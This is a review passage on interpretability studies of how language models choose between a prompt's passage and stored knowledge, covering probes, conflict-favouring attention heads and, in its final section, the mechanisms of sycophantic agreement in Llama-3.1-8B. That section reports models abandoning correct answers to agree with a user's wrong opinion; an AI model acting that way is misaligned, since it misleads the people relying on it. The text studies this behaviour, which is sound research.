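Zhao and colleagues' conflict probe classified whether the passage in the prompt supported or contradicted the answer the model gives without it. Its accuracy was at chance in the earliest layers, rose from about layer 8 and peaked at around 90% at layer 14 (a relative depth of 0.44). Their source probe, used only on prompts with contradicting passages, predicted whether the model would give the passage's answer or its own. Its accuracy improved until layer 16 (0.5). Zhao and colleagues conclude that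 the model detects the conflict first and chooses a source afterwards. *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise towards the middle layers in Gemma-2-9B. It uses the conflict signal to guide which layers to edit, such as layers 13 to 16 in Llama-3-8B.

The order is plausible, since a model would seem to need to detect a disagreement before resolving it. But the two-layer gap is only 0.06 of the model's depth, and both probes improve gradually over many layers, so their rises overlap. The probes also predict different labels on different sets of prompts. If the answer depends on many small influences, a probe for it might need more layers to reach its best performance, even if the model detected and resolved the disagreement together.

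The conflict probe also may not detect conflict between the passage and the model's stored knowledge. The main dataset, NQSwap, creates contradicting passages by replacing the answer with another name and leaving the surrounding text unchanged. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, criticise this method for producing shallow contradictions. For example, a passage might describe a capital on the Seine, with the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, but call the city London. A probe could detect that the name doesn't fit the rest of the passage, even if the model never retrieved "Paris" as its own answer.

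Clumsy replacement probably isn't the whole explanation, because Llama-2-7B showed the same peak on ConflictQA, for which GPT-4 wrote the contradicting passages. But a coherent false passage can still be improbable text. A cleaner test would use true and altered passages about facts the model doesn't know. If the probe still separated them, it would be detecting implausible text rather than a conflict with stored knowledge.

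Probes can also detect what a passage said when it doesn't conflict with stored knowledge. In *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 chat models passages that supported either the true answer to a question or a false one, then trained probes on the question's tokens to tell which passage came before. Information about the passage increased towards the upper layers. It appeared first at words naming the subject of the question and spread to other words in later layers. The pattern was much the same when the passages stated one of four invented passwords. The model can't have had any stored knowledge of these, so the probes must have been detecting what the passage said. The comparison with Zhao and colleagues is imperfect, because Ju and colleagues trained a separate probe for each fact, which could learn that fact's particular answers,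 while Zhao and colleagues' conflict probe had to work on new questions.

The depth of a conflict signal also depends on the kind of conflict. Yang and colleagues trained probes on each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to distinguish inputs containing contradictory passages from consistent versions of the same inputs. For most of their six types of conflict, the AUC passed 0.85 in the middle to late layers. (AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random conflicting input above a random consistent one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Conflicts over dates, and over different people or things with the same name, became readable earliest, while those that required reasoning or involved misinformation became readable later. For differences of viewpoint, the signal peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

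They saw a similar order in GPT-OSS-20B and attribute it to explicit markers, such as timestamps, that early layers can process. If so, these probes pick up several kinds of evidence for a conflict, and there may be no single layer at which a model detects one. A preference between sources can also exist without starting at a particular layer. Yang and colleagues found that, at every layer, the state for a prompt with several passages leaned towards the state produced by the first passage alone.

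### Predicting the source before the question

Researchers can sometimes predict which source a model will use before the model has processed the question. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) first recorded a model's unaided answers to simple factual prompts. They then put a contradicting statement before each prompt, using replacement answers to which the model assigned very low probability. For example, the model had to complete "Elvis Presley is a citizen of" after a statement that he is a citizen of Japan. The researchers labelled each output by whether it matched the statement or the model's unaided answer, and discarded any that matched neither.

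They trained probes on the attention and MLP outputs of four models and tested them on groups of relations absent from training. A probe trained on places and languages might, for example, be tested on companies and their products. The probes did best at the words that state the relation in the question ("is a citizen of"), where accuracy reached 87% at layer 15 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B. As a control, they probed the first token of the prompt, which comes before any contradiction, and accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.

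The probes also did better than chance at the contradicting word itself, "Japan" in the example. Tighidet and colleagues present this as an opportunity to catch harmful statements early. When the model reaches "Japan", it has not yet read the question, so the probe is predicting a choice the model can't have made yet. The probe probably detects something that makes one outcome more likely, such as how firmly the model associates Elvis with the United States. Likewise, a probe that predicts the source well from the last token at layer 10 doesn't show that the model has chosen by that layer.

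Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that experiments like this confuse where an answer comes from with how a model resolves a conflict. They built prompts from Wikipedia that left the model only one source for the answer. If a model could recall a name unaided, they removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to use stored knowledge. Otherwise, they left the name in for the model to copy.

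In Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the states for the two kinds of prompt largely overlapped in the early layers and separated in the middle and later layers. The best probes, which combined information from all layers, reached a macro-F1 of 0.96 (a measure of accuracy that counts both classes equally). Without retraining, they also outperformed Tighidet and colleagues' probe on the conflicts from that study.

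This weakens the case for a fixed order in which the model detects a conflict and then chooses a source, because a source signal appears in the middle layers even when there is no conflict. But the new probes also have a confound. All the stored-knowledge prompts concern names familiar to the model and all the context prompts concern unfamiliar ones, so a probe could be partly detecting familiarity. Classifiers that used only the text of the passages scored 0.65 to 0.67. The probes' success on real conflicts suggests that they detect more than familiarity or differences in the text, though familiar facts are also harder to override in a conflict.

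### Two documents that disagree

A model also has to choose between sources when both answers are in the prompt. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave small models a question and two documents with incompatible answers. In one case, the first document dates Ireland's independence to 1922 and the second to 1985. The model often gives one date without mentioning the other.

For each layer, the researchers averaged the states from runs in which the model followed each document and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. Projecting states from new runs onto this direction identified the chosen document almost perfectly at layer 13 of 24 in Qwen3.5-0.8B (relative depth 0.54, AUC 0.994) and at layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 3 1B (0.46, AUC 0.98). When they swapped the order of the documents, this method still identified the one the model had followed.

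These readings come from the tokens of the answer, and in Qwen the signal was much weaker at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the response. The "commitment" they show may therefore not be a decision made before the answer. Once the model has written "1985", the date is part of its input, and a probe could be detecting only which document contains that date.

Steering gives better evidence that the direction plays a part in the choice. In Qwen, the researchers added the direction over the last 32 prompt tokens and around the start of the answer. This raised the share of answers from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 32.2%, while random directions left it between 51% and 52.3%. In Gemma, the effect was real but tiny. Steering changed 28 answers in 960 runs, compared with 2 for a random direction.

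The choice may also happen before layer 13, since the layer where a probe works best can come well after the first layer with relevant information. Assefa and Cho used the logit lens to find the layer where one answer's first token gained an advantage over the other's. The median across 30 questions was between layers 4 and 5. The lens is unreliable that early, but they too conclude that a preference between the two answers exists before the layer-13 direction forms.

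The study also separates choosing a document from telling the user about the disagreement. When the prompt asked Qwen to report any conflict, only 35.3% of its responses did. Whether it would report a conflict was most readable at layer 17 (0.71), but less readable than its choice of document. The AUC was 0.77 for mentioning the conflict at all and 0.86 for mentioning it without taking a side. For Gemma, reporting was also most readable at layer 17 (0.65).

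Layer numbers give the order of events only within a single token position, because a model runs all its layers for one token before it generates the next. The layer-17 reading of whether the model discloses the conflict comes from just before the response begins, while the layer-13 reading of which document it chooses comes from the answer tokens. The layer-17 state is therefore computed first, so the layer numbers don't show that the model chooses a document before it decides whether to disclose the conflict.

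### Conflicts during written reasoning

In a model that writes out its reasoning, a conflict can affect some steps and not others. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in models that reason about images, in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*. Any two of the image, the prompt text and the model's stored knowledge can contradict each other, which gives three types of conflict. For example, a photograph of a blue banana would contradict what the model has learned about bananas.

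The researchers collected more than 7,500 chains of reasoning, had another language model mark the passages in which a conflict was active, and trained probes to predict these labels for each token. In two 28-layer models with 7 billion parameters, R1-Onevision and Ocean-R1, the probes worked best at layers 15 to 22 (0.54 to 0.79 of the model's depth) and got worse in later layers. In the 40-layer Llama-3.2V-11B, they had an AUC above 0.95 even at layer 39 (0.98 of the depth). The depth at which the probes worked well therefore differed between models by far more than the few layers that separate detection from choice in Llama-3-8B.

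Conflict was much harder to detect in individual tokens than in whole passages. The AUCs of 0.93 to 0.99 come from taking the highest score within each marked passage. When scored token by token, a probe missed 46.6% of the conflict tokens and wrongly flagged about 11% of the others. Some misses are unavoidable because many tokens in a marked passage are ordinary words.

The labels come from the model's own text, so it is hard to separate an internal conflict from the words that express it. A probe at layer 20 might respond to a phrase like "but the image shows". The study provides good evidence that conflict during reasoning can be read from the middle layers onwards, but weaker evidence that the model handles the conflict in those layers.

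### Conflicts between two memorised facts

A model's stored knowledge can contain a conflict if its training data includes two incompatible statements about the same person. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) created such conflicts by training models further on biographies of invented people. Of these people, 1,000 had two biographies that disagreed about one fact, such as which university the person attended, and another 1,000 had only one biography. They also trained a second copy of each model on the same data with the contradictions removed.

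The researchers then asked for the disputed fact and used the logit lens to measure entropy, or how widely each layer's prediction spread over different tokens. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell at the same rate in both copies until layer 40 (0.83). It then kept falling towards zero in the copy without contradictions but rose towards 1 in the other. An even split between two answers has an entropy of one bit, so the rise is consistent with both universities becoming likely. Entropy also diverged in the last few layers of the other three models they tested.

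Besides using the lens, Pham and colleagues copied the output of one attention layer at a time, at the last prompt token, from the model without contradictions into the one with them. The answer changed most often when they copied layer 44 in GPT2-XL, 14 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, 28 of 32 in OPT-2.7B and 35 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Copying that layer changed only 21% of answers in GPT2-XL, compared with 59% to 67% in the other models.

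These depths are well past the middle layers where Zhao and colleagues and Assefa and Cho could read a source. One likely reason is that the prompt gives the model nothing to compare. The model retrieves two answers to the same question, and they compete only once both are nearly ready for output. The methods also differ. Entropy under the logit lens can't register a disagreement between two candidates until the lens can decode them, but a probe could. A probe trained to separate people with one biography from people with two might find a difference much earlier than layer 40. The late depth is therefore strong evidence that the competition affects the output late, but much weaker evidence that the model first represents it late.

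### What a reading can miss, and what it can add

Halawi and colleagues regard a successful logit-lens reading as more meaningful than a successful probe. If the lens finds the correct answer, the answer lies along directions that the model's output step uses, and a suitable probe could find it too. The reverse doesn't hold, because a probe can use any direction. But the lens misses information that isn't in a form the output step uses, such as the "use the prompt" state in the France example. The lens has the same limitation when researchers use it to follow the effect of a user's stated opinion.

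High probe accuracy needs more checking. One older check, which Ju and colleagues describe, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If that probe does nearly as well, the original probe's accuracy reflects its capacity to memorise. Brink and colleagues use text-only classifiers to test whether the label can be predicted from the prompt text alone.

Accuracy can also hide differences between layers once it is close to 100%. Ju and colleagues instead measure how many bits of information about the label $Y$ a simple probe can extract from a layer's state $R$:

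$$I(R \to Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label without the state, which is 1 bit for two equally common labels. $H(Y \mid R)$ is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability that the best probe gives to the true label. A probe that always gives the right label a probability of 75% has perfect accuracy but extracts 0.58 bits. If that probability is 99%, it extracts 0.99 bits. Two layers with the same probe accuracy can therefore differ a lot in how clearly they separate the labels.

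None of these checks shows that the model uses the information the probe reads, and probes for deception have the same problem. Among the probes for source choice discussed here, the evidence of use is strongest for the direction that Assefa and Cho found in Qwen, because changing that direction also changed the model's answer.

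## Attention heads that favour the context or stored knowledge

A probe can't show which part of a layer added the information it detects. Attention heads are the obvious candidates, since only they can move "London" to the last position. A few heads in GPT-J seem to copy false labels this way. Early studies of knowledge conflict found some heads that promote the answer in the prompt and others that promote the stored one. If the same heads did this for every prompt, a developer could switch a model between context and stored knowledge by changing a few of them.

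### Changing one head, or sixty

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They measured each head's direct effect on the logits of "London", the answer in the context, and "Warsaw", the stored answer, and looked for heads that consistently favoured one of the two. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers and 384 heads, they picked out a "memory head" in layer 15 that favours "Warsaw" and an "in-context head" in layer 19 that favours "London".

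They then multiplied the memory head's value vectors by −0.7, which reverses the head's output and shrinks it by 30%. Across 62,992 combinations of country and false capital, the share of answers from the context rose from 26% to 86%, and the share from stored knowledge fell from 43% to 4%. The opposite change was much harder to produce, as amplifying the same head raised the share from stored knowledge only to 50%.

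Several findings suggest that this head is not a general switch between context and stored knowledge. The words its weights promote most strongly are largely place names, so it seems to supply geographical information rather than favour stored knowledge in general. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many fields, the model gave fewer answers of both kinds and more that matched neither source. Another sample of capital-city prompts led them to a different head, in layer 11, with a similar effect.

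The scaling also increased the number of answers that began with "The capital of [country] is" from 7,961 to 57,440. Of the answers that began this way, 92% gave the false city, so part of the effect may come from the model repeating the prompt's sentence, including the city.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, changed many heads at once in eight models. They first traced what reaches the last position in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL by blocking that position's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. The relation in the question ("capital") mattered first, then the country, and from the middle layers on, the words of the prompt's false statement. When the model answered from stored knowledge, blocking attention to the false city made the stored answer more probable, while blocking attention to the country's name in the same statement made it less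 probable. Stored knowledge evidently also reaches the last position through attention, after early MLPs have added facts about the country at the position of its name.

Jin and colleagues scored each head by replacing its output with the one it produced on an altered prompt. In that prompt, a meaningless token replaced the false city or, in the search for memory heads, the country. They held all the other heads at their original outputs so that those heads could not compensate for the change. They then zeroed the heads that most favoured the unwanted source, usually 5% of the total, or 60 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL. On capital cities, zeroing context heads raised the average share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and zeroing memory heads raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

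Jin and colleagues conclude that these heads are universal, because zeroing heads chosen using questions about capitals also shifted answers about languages, countries and continents. But the results were uneven. In Llama-2-13B, zeroing the context heads on questions about continents cut context answers from 93.3% to 45.4%, but raised stored answers only from 5.6% to 11.9%. More than 40% of the answers then came from neither source, so on these questions zeroing the heads impaired the model's answers more than it shifted them to stored knowledge.

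### Promoting a fact by suppressing the copy

A head can also favour the remembered answer without retrieving it. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the false answer more probability than the true one 96% of the time. Attention contributed more than the MLPs to the gap between the two answers, and almost none of the gap arose before layer 5 of the model's 12 layers, which are numbered 0 to 11. Heads in layers 7, 9 and 10 promoted the false answer. Other heads suppressed it, and two of these, one in layer 10 and one in layer 11, accounted for almost 70% of the suppression.

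Those two heads attend mainly to "Google" and lower its logit without raising that of "Apple", so "Apple" gains only relative to "Google". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention from the last position to "Google" by five, true answers rose from 4% to about 50%. In the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B, doing the same in three heads, in layers 17, 20 and 21, raised them from 30% to about 50%. These are large effects for such small changes. Calling these "memory heads" would be misleading, though, because they work by suppressing a copied word.

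The label "context head" can also mislead. One of the GPT-2 heads that promoted "Google", head 0 in layer 10, also helps with ordinary recall. According to *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), it carries the country's name to the last position when the model answers a capital-city question, and it amplifies an answer that is already strong there. The head is active across a variety of tasks, so an apparent preference for the context in one experiment may just be a general tendency to move words and strengthen the leading candidate.

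Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments. They found that GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on only 5,179 of the original 10,000 prompts even without the false statement, although the dataset was supposed to contain only facts the model knew. After they rebuilt the datasets, the main results held for GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B.

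The results were much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. Only one head, in layer 27, strongly promoted the copied word, and support for the true word was spread over many heads. Switching off the layer-27 head, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the true word (in layers 28 and 31), raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues couldn't tell whether Llama's heads are less specialised or the logit lens misses the specialised ones. About half of each word's final logit appeared only in the last layer, which their methods don't explain.

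The effect also varied by subject within GPT-2 small. Boosting the two suppressing heads made true answers more common than copied ones for cars, computers and the internet, but copied answers remained more common for every other subject. More than half of the original prompts were about cars or electronics, and many of the product names contain the answer, as in "Honda Aviator" or "Microsoft Office 2007". Once the heads have suppressed a copied word such as "Google", the model may often be taking the company's name from the product's name, which would be another kind of copying.

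Rewording the prompt worked about as well as changing the heads. When the second half became a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), GPT-2 small gave the true answer 50% of the time, compared with 5% when the prompt repeated the sentence. Boosting the two heads as well almost eliminated the copied word, but about a third of the answers were then neither the copied word nor the true answer, as expected if the heads only suppress the copied word ("Google") and don't supply the true answer ("Apple").

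### Heads with two roles

The same head can even favour different sources depending on how the prompt words the conflict. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compared prompts with no false statement, one false sentence, or a coherent paragraph built around that sentence (for example, one that describes Beijing as the heart of France). They zeroed the attention part or the MLP of one layer at a time in a 26-layer Gemma model. Only six of the attention parts and one of the MLPs made the stored answer more probable in all three versions when zeroed.

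They also picked the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the context answer in the one-sentence version, by 0.11 to 0.18. In the paragraph version, removing two of these heads lowered that probability instead, by 0.17 for one and 0.13 for the other. By this test, the same head can support stored knowledge when the context is one sentence and support the context when it is a paragraph.

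Some of this reversal may come from the stored answer's different starting probabilities. With a false paragraph, it began at only about 0.03, so almost any damage to the model could raise it. With no conflict, it began high and almost any damage lowered it. Comparing logits instead of probabilities would reduce this problem. But general damage can't explain everything, because removing the other two heads raised the probability of the context answer in the paragraph version too.

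Li and colleagues use a toy model to show how one head can have two roles. Suppose a head gives attention score $a_c$ to the word it could copy and $a_s$ to the subject of the question. It writes the copied word with strength $w_c$ and the remembered fact about the subject with strength $w_s$. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the remembered fact wins when

$$e^{a_s}\, w_s > e^{a_c}\, w_c$$

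If the two writing strengths are equal and the copied word's score is higher by 1, the head favours the copied word by a factor of 2.7. A different prompt can change the scores and reverse the outcome, even with the same weights. The analysis also shows that ordinary training on both recall and copying can produce such a head, though it shows this only for a very simplified transformer.

Removing several heads together is risky because one head can have two roles. For example, an early head might mark each word with the word before it, and a later head might use these marks to find and copy "London". Removing either one stops the copying, so both look like context heads. But removing only the early head makes the later head attend to "France" and write "Paris", while removing both heads removes "Paris" as well. In Gemma, when the prompt contained a false paragraph, zeroing the single most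 helpful head raised the probability of the stored answer from 0.03 to 0.12. Zeroing more of the top heads raised it to 0.24, but zeroing still more lowered it to 0.14.

Their solution is to run the model twice. They first use four examples to select heads that have the desired effect in every version of the conflict. They then run the prompt once without changes and save those heads' outputs. On the second run, they add a positive or negative multiple of each saved output to the head's new output. In the France example, the second run subtracts the "London" that the later head wrote the first time, even if that head now writes "Paris".

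The table gives the percentage of correct answers from stored knowledge, averaged over six kinds of fact. Li and colleagues chose the heads using only facts about capital cities.

| Model | Method | No conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Unchanged | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma | Zeroing heads, as in Jin and colleagues | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma | Scaling heads in one run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
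| Gemma | Running twice | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Unchanged | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | Zeroing heads, as in Jin and colleagues | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Scaling heads in one run | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Running twice | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

In Llama-2-7B, zeroing heads handled a false sentence almost as well as running the model twice, and fell behind only when the conflicting text was a paragraph. In Gemma, zeroing heads also removed much of the model's accuracy on questions without any conflict. Running the model twice can also make it favour the context. On five tasks that require following the context, it raised Llama-2-7B's average accuracy from 34.9% to 66.6%.

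So a list of heads can transfer from capitals to athletes and company headquarters within one model, as long as researchers select the heads on several kinds of prompt, even though lists failed to transfer elsewhere. This transfer doesn't show that the selected heads make the choice, because increasing a head's output could work just as well if the head only carries one of the answers.

### Facts and prompts that shift the balance

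Most of these lists of heads came from one or two prompt templates, and small changes to a template can change which source a model uses. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the behavioural part of the study by Yu and colleagues on 31 models, with capital cities and five other kinds of fact. Yu and colleagues had found that models rely more on stored knowledge for countries that appear often in the training data. Fouilhé and colleagues saw this pattern clearly in 17 of the 31 models, but not in Qwen3-14B or Qwen3-32B. Those two models may have been trained on so much text that they learned even obscure capitals well.

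Larger models also relied more on stored knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and the share of stored answers. But this is partly because small models haven't stored the facts. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test even without a conflict, so their context answers to those questions are weak evidence of how they resolve conflicts. Further training as an assistant had no consistent effect. It raised the share of stored answers by an average of 21 percentage points in Ministral-3's Instruct models and lowered it by 13 points in Qwen3.

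The wording of the question had a larger effect than any of these. After the same false statement, Qwen3-14B never gave the stored capital in the "Q: … A:" format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt continued with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A researcher who searched for heads using only the first format would have no stored answers to study.

The text between the false statement and the question also affects how often a model gives the context answer. Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells raised the share of context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but lowered it by 39 percentage points in a 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 model. A coherent paragraph supporting the false statement had a more consistent effect, increasing the share in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points.

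Fouilhé and colleagues didn't examine individual heads, so their results can't show that the heads' roles changed along with the answers. The direct evidence for such a change comes from Li and colleagues' comparison of sentences and paragraphs. Still, a list of heads from a single template needs testing on other wordings before anyone relies on it.

### Where the heads sit

Most of the heads that researchers have identified are in the second half of the network. The layer numbers below are those given in the studies, and the numbers in brackets are relative depths.

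| Model (layers) | Study | Heads favouring stored knowledge | Heads favouring the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small (12) | Ortu and colleagues | 10, 11 (0.83, 0.92) | 7, 9, 10 (0.58 to 0.83) |
| Pythia-1.4B (24) | Yu and colleagues | 15 (0.63) | 19 (0.79) |
| Pythia-2.8B (32) | Yu and colleagues | 17 (0.53) | 17 (0.53) |
| GPT2-XL (48) | Yu and colleagues | 35 (0.73) | 25 or 29, as the paper gives both (0.52 or 0.60) |
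| Llama-3.1-8B (32) | Dotsinski and colleagues | 28, 31 (0.88, 0.97) | 27 (0.84) |

The order of the two kinds of head varies between models. The head that favours stored knowledge comes before the one that favours the context in Pythia-1.4B, but after it in GPT2-XL. Their depths range from about the middle of the network to the last layer.

These heads appear late partly because of how the studies looked for them. All the studies in the table selected heads by their direct effect on the two answers' logits, which favours late heads because early heads may act mainly through later layers. Zeroing a head also captures these indirect effects. Li and colleagues used this method and singled out four heads in layers 8 to 15 of 26, at relative depths of 0.31 to 0.58.

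Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025) give the fullest map of these heads in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*. They estimated each head's contribution to the answer by working backwards from the answer's logit, both for questions with a passage that gives a false answer and for questions with no passage. They then ranked the heads by their contribution with the passage relative to their contribution without it, and called the top 100 in-context heads and the bottom 100 parametric heads.

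In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 20 heads of the relevant kind lowered the model's recall of the expected answer by 14% to 64%, depending on the test, while removing random heads barely changed it. Kahardipraja and colleagues chose the heads using one set of questions, NQ-Swap, but removing them also reduced performance on another, TriviaQA. In-context heads in the middle layers processed the instructions, and those in later layers copied the answer from the passage.

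This gives a plausible order of events, but it doesn't show which heads determine the answer when the passage and stored knowledge conflict. The method finds the heads that retrieve from each source by comparing a task that requires the passage with one that requires stored knowledge. It also counts only positive contributions, so it would miss heads like the two in GPT-2 small that suppress the copied word. Removing parametric heads made the model somewhat better at giving the passage's false answer, which is a slight sign that the two groups compete.

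The evidence that attention in the middle and later layers plays a role is much stronger than the evidence for any particular list of "memory heads". Even if a late head reliably writes "London", the model may have chosen that answer earlier, because what a head attends to depends on the output of earlier layers. Minder and colleagues could switch Llama-3.1-8B between context and stored knowledge by setting one component of the residual stream after layer 16, while the heads that Dotsinski and colleagues found in the same model are in layers 27 to 31. The two studies used different prompts, but one possible explanation for both results is that the middle layers select a source and the late heads retrieve its answer.

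## Sycophancy: when a stated opinion changes the answer

A user who writes "I believe the answer is B" adds a claim to the context, much like the false sentence about the capital of France. Sycophantic agreement occurs when the model then answers B, although it would have correctly answered D without the user's opinion. Researchers have studied this most closely in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. Three kinds of evidence from that model place the opinion's effect at about layers 12, 17 and 23.

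### One behaviour at three depths

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a user's wrong opinion before multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Seven models of similar size chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. These rates overstate how often a model gave up a correct answer, because they include questions the models couldn't answer anyway, and random guessing would agree with the user 25% of the time.

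They then used the logit lens to compare the scores of the four letters at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. In the first ten layers, the model favoured neither the correct letter nor the user's letter. Between layers 16 and 19, the correct letter began to score higher when the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's letter began to score higher when it contained one.

Wang and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the lens's predictions with and without the opinion, and report that it peaks around layer 23. They conclude that the model's preference shifts first and that a deeper change in its representations follows. But the KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so a large change in the ranking of the four answer letters hardly affects it while the lens still gives most of its probability to other tokens. The later peak could just mark where the letters come to dominate the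 prediction.

Their patching result doesn't help locate the choice. They patched at layer 32, the last layer, because it had the highest KL divergence in this part of the paper, and a patch that late changes the answer wherever the choice was made. Copying in the state from the prompt without an opinion cut agreement by 36%, and the reverse copy raised it to 47%.

*Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a patching experiment that can separate the depths. It uses three prompts for each of a set of science, medicine and engineering questions from MMLU. In one example, the model answers the plain prompt correctly with D, helium. The second prompt adds the user's opinion that the answer is B, hydrogen, and the model switches to B. The third contains no opinion but swaps the two labels, so helium is now B, and the model answers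 B again, this time correctly.

The label-swapped prompt is a control. Swapping the labels and adding a user's opinion both change the answer from D to B, so any effect that appears in both cases probably comes from how the model ordinarily finds the answer's letter. Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly under every swap and that a wrong opinion could flip. Of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B reliably answered, 32.8% had at least one wrong option that flipped the answer when the user endorsed it.

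They copied the last token's state from the plain run into each of the other two runs, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back. Let $\Delta$ be the logit of the plain run's letter minus the logit of the letter in the changed run. The normalised logit difference at layer $\ell$ is

$$\bar{\Delta}(\ell) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}(\ell) - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{changed}}}$$

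A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the plain run's preference. Suppose D leads B by 4 in the plain run and trails it by 2 when the user favours B. If patching layer 14 gives D a lead of 1, the value is $(1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.5$. The patch has undone half of the opinion's effect, which is enough here to make the model answer D again.

With the label-swapped prompt, the value stayed near zero until layer 16 and jumped at layer 17, but with the opinion it began to rise around layer 12. The logit lens showed all four letters near 25% until layer 16, with or without the opinion. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers the opinion at the last token several layers before it retrieves an answer, and that the opinion then biases the retrieval.

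Unlike the heads in the invented France example, the later heads here don't fully undo the patch by attending to the prompt again. Much of the opinion's influence evidently passes through the last token's state at these layers, although the lens doesn't yet show an answer there.

| Finding in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Study | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching the last token begins to undo the opinion's effect | Chen and colleagues | about 12 | 0.38 |
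| Patching transfers the letter itself, and the lens shows it | Chen and colleagues | 17 | 0.53 |
| The lens's preferences part with and without the opinion | Wang and colleagues | 16–19 | 0.50–0.59 |
| The lens's full predictions differ most | Wang and colleagues | about 23 | 0.72 |

Chen and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 31, while Wang and colleagues have a layer 32, so a one-layer difference between the two studies is not meaningful. The gap between layers 12 and 17 comes from a single study, and it is the best evidence that the opinion arrives before the answer. Minder and colleagues switched the same model between context and stored knowledge using a component after layer 16, just before retrieval starts.

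### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues next patched one attention head at a time. From layer 17 on, the heads that mattered for the opinion also mattered for the label swap (correlation 0.85 across heads), so they seem to retrieve whatever answer the model will give. Before layer 17, the correlation was only 0.26, and a few heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, had a large effect only when the prompt contained an opinion. Probes could read the user's letter from these heads' output, but not the correct letter.

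A very small number of these heads account for most of the behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B. In an experiment using only questions where the opinion had flipped the answer, replacing the output of the top four opinion heads with their output from the plain run left only 13.5% of the answers sycophantic. Zeroing heads is cruder because it also removes anything else they do, but zeroing a single head raised accuracy by up to 44 percentage points when the prompt included a wrong opinion, and lowered accuracy on plain prompts by at most 6 points.

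However, the accuracy figures come from the same kind of short factual question. A head that carries a user's wrong opinion presumably carries a right one too, so a model without that head might respond less well to valid corrections.

The signal is more spread out in the other two models Chen and colleagues studied. Patching the top ten opinion heads left 18.6% of answers sycophantic in Mistral-7B and 23.0% in Gemma-2-9B. Zeroing any one head helped by at most 16 to 18 points. Retrieval began at layer 18 of 32 in Mistral and layer 28 of 42 in Gemma (relative depths of 0.56 and 0.67).

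Results from three other versions of the task are evidence that the early heads do more than copy the letter "B" from the user's sentence. In the first, the model answered trivia questions in its own words, so there were no letters to copy. In the second, the user proposed the wrong answer in a second turn, after the model had answered correctly. In the third, the user described the answer without using any of its words, for example calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. In each version, 8 of the 10 most important early heads in Llama were the same as in the original task.

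The opinion heads also don't seem to carry the answer's content. Chen and colleagues took a head's output on one trivia question and pasted it into a run on an unrelated question. The first question's wrong answer became much more probable when the output came from a retrieval head, but the effect was about a fifth as large with an opinion head. Opinion heads plausibly write something like "the option the user named", which later heads must look up in the prompt. This would explain why the logit lens shows no answer there.

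Seven of the ten early heads are also among the top ten in the base model, the version before Meta trained it as an assistant. The strongest early heads have more than twice the effect in the assistant version as in the base model (0.116 against 0.051), while the retrieval heads are almost unchanged. So assistant training seems to have amplified a mechanism the base model already had.

### "Are you sure?" works differently

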